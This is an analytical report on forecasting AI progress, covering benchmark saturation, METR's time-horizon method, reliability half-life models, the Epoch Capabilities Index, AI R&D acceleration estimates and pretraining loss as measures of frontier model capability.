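The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with an official score of 7.8%. Official scores come from hidden games that are harder than the public ones, so that comparison exaggerates the effect of the settings. For the same reason, we can't conclude from the 38.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5, which has an official score of 30.2%.

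ARC Prize defended its standard setup because it treats every company's models alike. It now reports a second score for models that use their provider's own way of managing memory. The two series tell different stories:

| Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports the 100% score, which leaves no room for further progress, while scores on the standard setup can still rise. A chart that joined Opus 5's 30.2% in July to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in September would show a rise of 70 points in six weeks, but more than half of that rise would come from the change of setup. Both setups are valid, since the standard one compares models under identical conditions and the provider's is closer to what a customer would use.

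The SWE-bench record has similar breaks. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their 87% forecast to scores from many different scaffolds, so part of the trend they extended came from better scaffolds. When OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro, scores restarted at 23.3%.

Running the same models on an old and a new test can join the two series of scores, but only if the difference between the tests is about the same for every model. On Terminal-Bench it varied widely. Between versions 2.1 and 4, the log-odds of success fell by 1.9 for GPT-6 Astra, 3.3 for Kimi K3 and 3.5 for SWE-2. A forecaster who used only Kimi K3 to convert the scores would have predicted about 24% for GPT-6 Astra on version 4, but it scored 57.9%.

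### How fast benchmarks saturate

Forecasts fail near a ceiling, so it helps to know how soon a benchmark is likely to reach one. Akhtar and colleagues applied their saturation index to 60 text-based benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. They classed 42.9% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years as saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

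That difference is small and could be chance. Age predicted saturation more consistently in a model that accounted for other properties, but the data compare different benchmarks at a single point in time, so they don't show how quickly any one of them saturated. A benchmark that developers stopped using early may also never have had its top scores updated.

The study also found that larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly built into the index, because its margin of error shrinks as a benchmark grows. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, but the study included only four private benchmarks, which is too few to conclude much. The ARC puzzles do show one way a private benchmark could become saturated. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

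Individual cases show more clearly how fast benchmarks saturate. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, within eighteen months of its release. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified eighteen months after its release. The first ARC-AGI benchmark remained difficult from 2019 to 2024. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% on the second benchmark, sixteen months after its release in March 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, using its provider's setup, reached 99.9% on the third less than six months after release. Three benchmarks from one organisation don't establish a general rule, but a two-year forecast on a new benchmark should allow for saturation within that period.

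The way benchmarks saturate is also a problem for S-curves, which assume that the upper half of the rise mirrors the lower half. The last tasks may be much harder than the rest, or broken, in which case progress will slow sooner than the curve predicts.

### What a correct score forecast leaves out

Even an exact forecast of the 80.9% score would not have shown how useful the agents would be, because METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The survey's median forecast for RE-Bench was almost exact, but Epoch AI argues that a good score on it doesn't show that agents can automate AI research, because RE-Bench's tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, unlike research on a codebase of millions of lines.

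Benchmarks can also make agents look less useful than they turn out to be. The survey's respondents expected unusually fast progress on benchmarks, but they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one would have raised the forecast to only about $19 billion. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since customers also pay for experiments that fail.

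The AI Futures Project found a similar split in its own predictions. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than forecast in AI 2027, while the speed-up that AI gives to AI research was behind schedule, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Across all its quantitative measures, the group estimated progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the scenario's rapid "takeoff" to superintelligence would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. SWE-bench Verified was only one of the measures, but a ceiling on its scores would make the overall pace look slower than it was and the projected takeoff too late.

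Accurate benchmark forecasts also don't show whose view of the future is right. Survey participants who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Some of the second group may expect the same scores but doubt that high scores lead quickly to useful work. Testing that would take a long record of how often people accept agents' work in practice, but METR's maintainer reviews cover only five models.

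## Measures meant to outlast single benchmarks: time horizons, combined indices and training loss

Because single benchmarks saturate quickly, some groups have built measures that can stay useful for longer. METR converts success on tasks of different lengths into a time horizon, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish how well their models predict text. None of these measures is capped at 100%, but time horizons and the index still need tasks that the newest models sometimes fail.

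### How METR calculates a time horizon

The 50% time horizon from METR's maintainer study, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, counts the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent spends, which is usually several times shorter. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works now:

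1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
2. The agent attempts each task six times. Graders mark the trials automatically, and people review any that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line each time the human time doubles.
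4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports where it crosses 80%.

If *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time and *h* the 50% horizon, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls. An agent with a horizon of 64 minutes and a *b* of 1 would complete 50% of 64-minute tasks, 73% of 32-minute tasks and 88% of 16-minute tasks.

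Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) got almost the same result, 196.5 days, from a larger set of tasks. Growth has been faster in recent years. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole record but 165 days for models released since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, gives four months. Forecasts depend heavily on which figure is used. In a year, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 43 hours with the 196.5-day figure and 96 hours with the four-month one.

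METR's human times come from people who don't know the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project would finish sooner. The tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work.

### Too few long tasks

METR's task set is close to saturation. In January 2026 it contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't complete. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to saturation, the small number of very long tasks, and human completion times that are often guesses. Only 19 of the software tasks had estimated lengths above eight hours. In May, when METR added an early version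 of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A simplified example shows how much a few tasks can matter. Suppose an agent passes 90% of four-hour tasks, and the only longer tasks are five that take 16 hours. Drawing METR's kind of curve through the two success rates gives these horizons:

| 16-hour tasks passed | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 13 hours |
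| 3 of 5 | 22 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 171 hours |

One more success moves the horizon from under a day to about a month of full-time work. If one of the five tasks is broken and nobody can pass it fairly, the 171-hour agent may have passed every task it could. METR's actual fit uses many more tasks and is less fragile, but it has the same weakness once an agent passes nearly all the short tasks.

The estimates also depend more on how METR analyses the data. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human times affect the horizons. If those times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about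 eight months of progress at the long-run pace. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves their growth rate unchanged.

A steady doubling time doesn't mean that ability grows steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modest gain in ability could greatly lengthen a model's horizon within the easier range, making progress there look faster than it was.

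In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. By early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative. The interval around the new estimate ran from a few hours to more than a week of work, so the estimate alone couldn't show whether the forecast was too low, but ten months remained for further growth.

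The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR updated its tasks in November, adding much longer ones and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Such tasks can measure higher levels of capability, but they lack the main convenience of the older ones because people have to grade the work.

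### From half the time to nearly always

Few companies would give unsupervised work to an agent that fails half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how long a task an agent can complete more reliably. Suppose that for every minute of human work a task contains, the agent has the same chance of making an error that ruins the result. Its chance of success then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work, like the remaining share of a radioactive substance:

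*p* = 2^(−*t* / *h*)

To find the horizon for a success rate *q*, multiply *h* by ln(*q*)/ln(0.5). For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, this gives:

| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

Ord calculates that if time horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon, and each further nine of reliability takes another two years. This forecast would be useful to deployers if the model were right.

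METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts, and the gap is larger for newer AI models. The GPT-5 figures below are METR's, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Half-life prediction for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 1 h 10 min | about 3 h 50 min |

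Success therefore falls quickly at first and then more slowly. One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because a good start makes the rest easier. Ord accepted this in 2026, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

The other explanation, which Ord had raised in a footnote in 2025, is that some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 40 hours on one kind of task and one hour on another, and the benchmark contains equal numbers of each. Its overall 50% horizon is about 3.9 hours and its 80% horizon is 42 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.18, the same as GPT-5's, even though the chance of failure per minute is constant within each task. A deployer who could tell the two kinds apart could expect 80% success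 on tasks of nearly 13 hours of the first kind, but only 19 minutes of the second.

Zhao proves that these explanations cannot be distinguished from the curve alone. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. Repeated trials help because they show how much tasks differ. If every task had the same constant failure rate, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of passing four trials out of four would be four times shorter than its 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found it was only about 2.4 times shorter. This is the pattern that pass^k showed on tau-bench, where failures were concentrated on particular tasks. METR reports the same pattern for GPT-5, which always passed about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours,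 always failed about a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

Even repeated trials don't show whether the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this question with two open models on a synthetic task that a program could check step by step. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the *first* steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for much of the drop. A synthetic task is very different from a software project, but the result is a reason not to predict an agent's success on a long job by multiplying its success rates on short ones.

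METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks could change the answer completely. Estimates extrapolated from existing results differ widely. For Claude Opus 4.6, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while the curve implied by METR's 50% and 80% figures gives about 20 seconds. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others. That may be true, but a company also needs to know how long the horizon is now.

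### Time horizons at work

The horizon on real work seems much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal research tasks. Its ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks and 9 minutes on Google's. The extrapolated horizons for the same models were between six and seven hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

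Naam estimated those longer horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, not from METR measurements, so an error in the conversion would change the ratios. Naam also discusses the objection that some requests inside a company may be impossible. If a fifth of requests were impossible at every task length, the 80% horizon would be close to zero however good the agent was. These problems make the factor of 33 unreliable, but a large gap is believable, given how far Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon shrank when maintainers, rather than SWE-bench's tests, graded its work.

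Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's trend would suggest. If that continued, a forecaster could be right about the next METR horizon and still expect too much of agents at work. But the record covers only four months at one company, and researchers may give better agents harder jobs.

### One scale for many benchmarks

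The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, keeps a series going by linking benchmarks through models that have taken more than one of them. Each model has a single ability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *s*:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = *s* × (*C* − *D*)

Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the available scores together. It can then drop a saturated benchmark, because the remaining, harder benchmarks are already on the same scale.

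In a small example, every benchmark has a steepness of 1 and the old one has a difficulty of 0:

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 4 |

A's scores have log-odds of 1 on the old benchmark and −2 on the new one, so the new one is 3 units harder. B's scores give the same difference. C was not tested on the old benchmark, but its 73% on the new one has log-odds of 1, and adding the 3-unit difference places it at 4. It would therefore have scored about 98% on the old benchmark.

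Now suppose that B is the only model with scores on both benchmarks, and that memorized answers raised its old score from 88% to 95%. The new benchmark then appears to be 4 units harder instead of 3, and C's estimated ability rises to 5, which makes the apparent progress from A to C a third too large. Every later model tested only on the new benchmark gets the same extra unit, even if its own training was clean. Adding A's score on the new benchmark would cut the error roughly in half, and adding many clean models with scores on both would make it small. Adding more models doesn't help if most of them memorized the same answers.

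Even without contamination, a combined index can be unreliable when few models have been tested on both of the benchmarks it links. If an index linked the old and new versions of Terminal-Bench through a single model, the result would depend heavily on which model was used, because some models' scores fell far more than others'. A single ability number also can't represent a model that is unusually good at one kind of test. If broken tasks limit the highest possible score to 84%, the missing 16 points will count as a lack of ability in a formula that allows scores up to 100%.

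The pace of the index depends on which benchmarks it contains. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of progress and found it in three, around the time developers began training models to reason at length. The gains were concentrated in coding and mathematics. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, fits a single straight line. Models get five attempts at those tasks and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. The faster trend may not apply to a company whose work resembles WeirdML more than a coding contest.

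A higher index also doesn't mean a model is dependable. Agents A and B from the first section, with the same average success but very different failures, would get the same score.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

An internal version of the index, called AECI, is the main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably explains most of the acceleration.

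Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. METR also says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

The public part depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the index jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept its earlier pace. With the internal models included, the index rises at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well.

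These readings lead to different forecasts. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, 1.9 times the old pace, which was therefore about 15. The index would rise another 29 points over the next year if the new pace holds, or about 25 if Mythos was a single jump. Applying METR's whole range to the index gives a rise of 20 to 46 points.

If AI is causing the acceleration, progress could speed up further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up researchers' work. Progress comes from larger training runs and more efficient methods. If training runs are growing no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only researchers' work has sped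 up, it must have sped up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra's rough estimate for today is higher, at ten times, because the easier discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff put it at about 12 times.

The result depends on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally. If labour counted for only a third, the required speed-up would be 8 to 27 times. Staff estimates are weak evidence, as are the answers to METR's own survey on time savings. Cotra concludes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That follows only if faster research keeps producing faster research, and about a year of accelerated data is still too little to check this by fitting a curve.

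METR's estimate is also of little use to a deployer assessing reliability, because it describes how fast models improve, not how good they are. If an agent's success rate rises from 90% to 95% in six months instead of a year, it has improved twice as fast but still fails on one request in 20. The estimate is further limited to well-specified tasks, whereas customers often leave out information an agent needs.

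### Training loss

Training loss is measured on text, so it doesn't require tasks. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to improve it at jobs such as coding. Pretraining loss measures the result of the first stage. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model gives a probability to each token that actually comes next in a text, and loss is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. A probability of 50% contributes 0.69 and one of 80% contributes 0.22, so lower loss is better. Loss is also called log-perplexity.

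*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5 on the same code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company had kept out of their training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare models this way and to base shared safety standards on such comparisons. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The old pace raised the typical probability of the correct token by about 2% a year, and the new one raises it by 17%, for example from 60% to 70%.

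The forecast depends on why the slope changed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. On this account, a model from around March 2026 combined two years of research, and larger training runs followed. If so, the average over the whole period may be a better guide than the latest slope. Across both lines, the total fall is about 0.19 in four years, or 0.047 a year, which is twice the old pace but less than a third of the new one. The data can't yet rule out this explanation, because the new slope is based on a few models over nine months.

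Loss has a lower limit too, though nobody knows where it is. Some text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. A fall of 0.156 a year must therefore slow eventually. Loss on code can also fall because a developer adds more code to the training data, without a matching gain in other abilities.

More importantly for forecasts of agents, loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but also notes this omission. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same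 loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, but indices of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, published on December 5, that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason before answering. Indices include that skill, but loss doesn't, because it scores the prediction of one token at a time. Until the hypothesis is tested, a sevenfold change in loss shouldn't be treated as a sevenfold change in what agents can do.

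Production reliability is even harder to predict from loss. Developers measure loss before the model has learned to act as an agent, and without the scaffold, tools or permissions it will have in use. Loss is also an average that weights every token equally, so in a refund record, the digit that decides whether the customer gets $30 or $300 counts as much as a comma. A model could become much better at predicting the rest of the record and still get that digit wrong as often as before.
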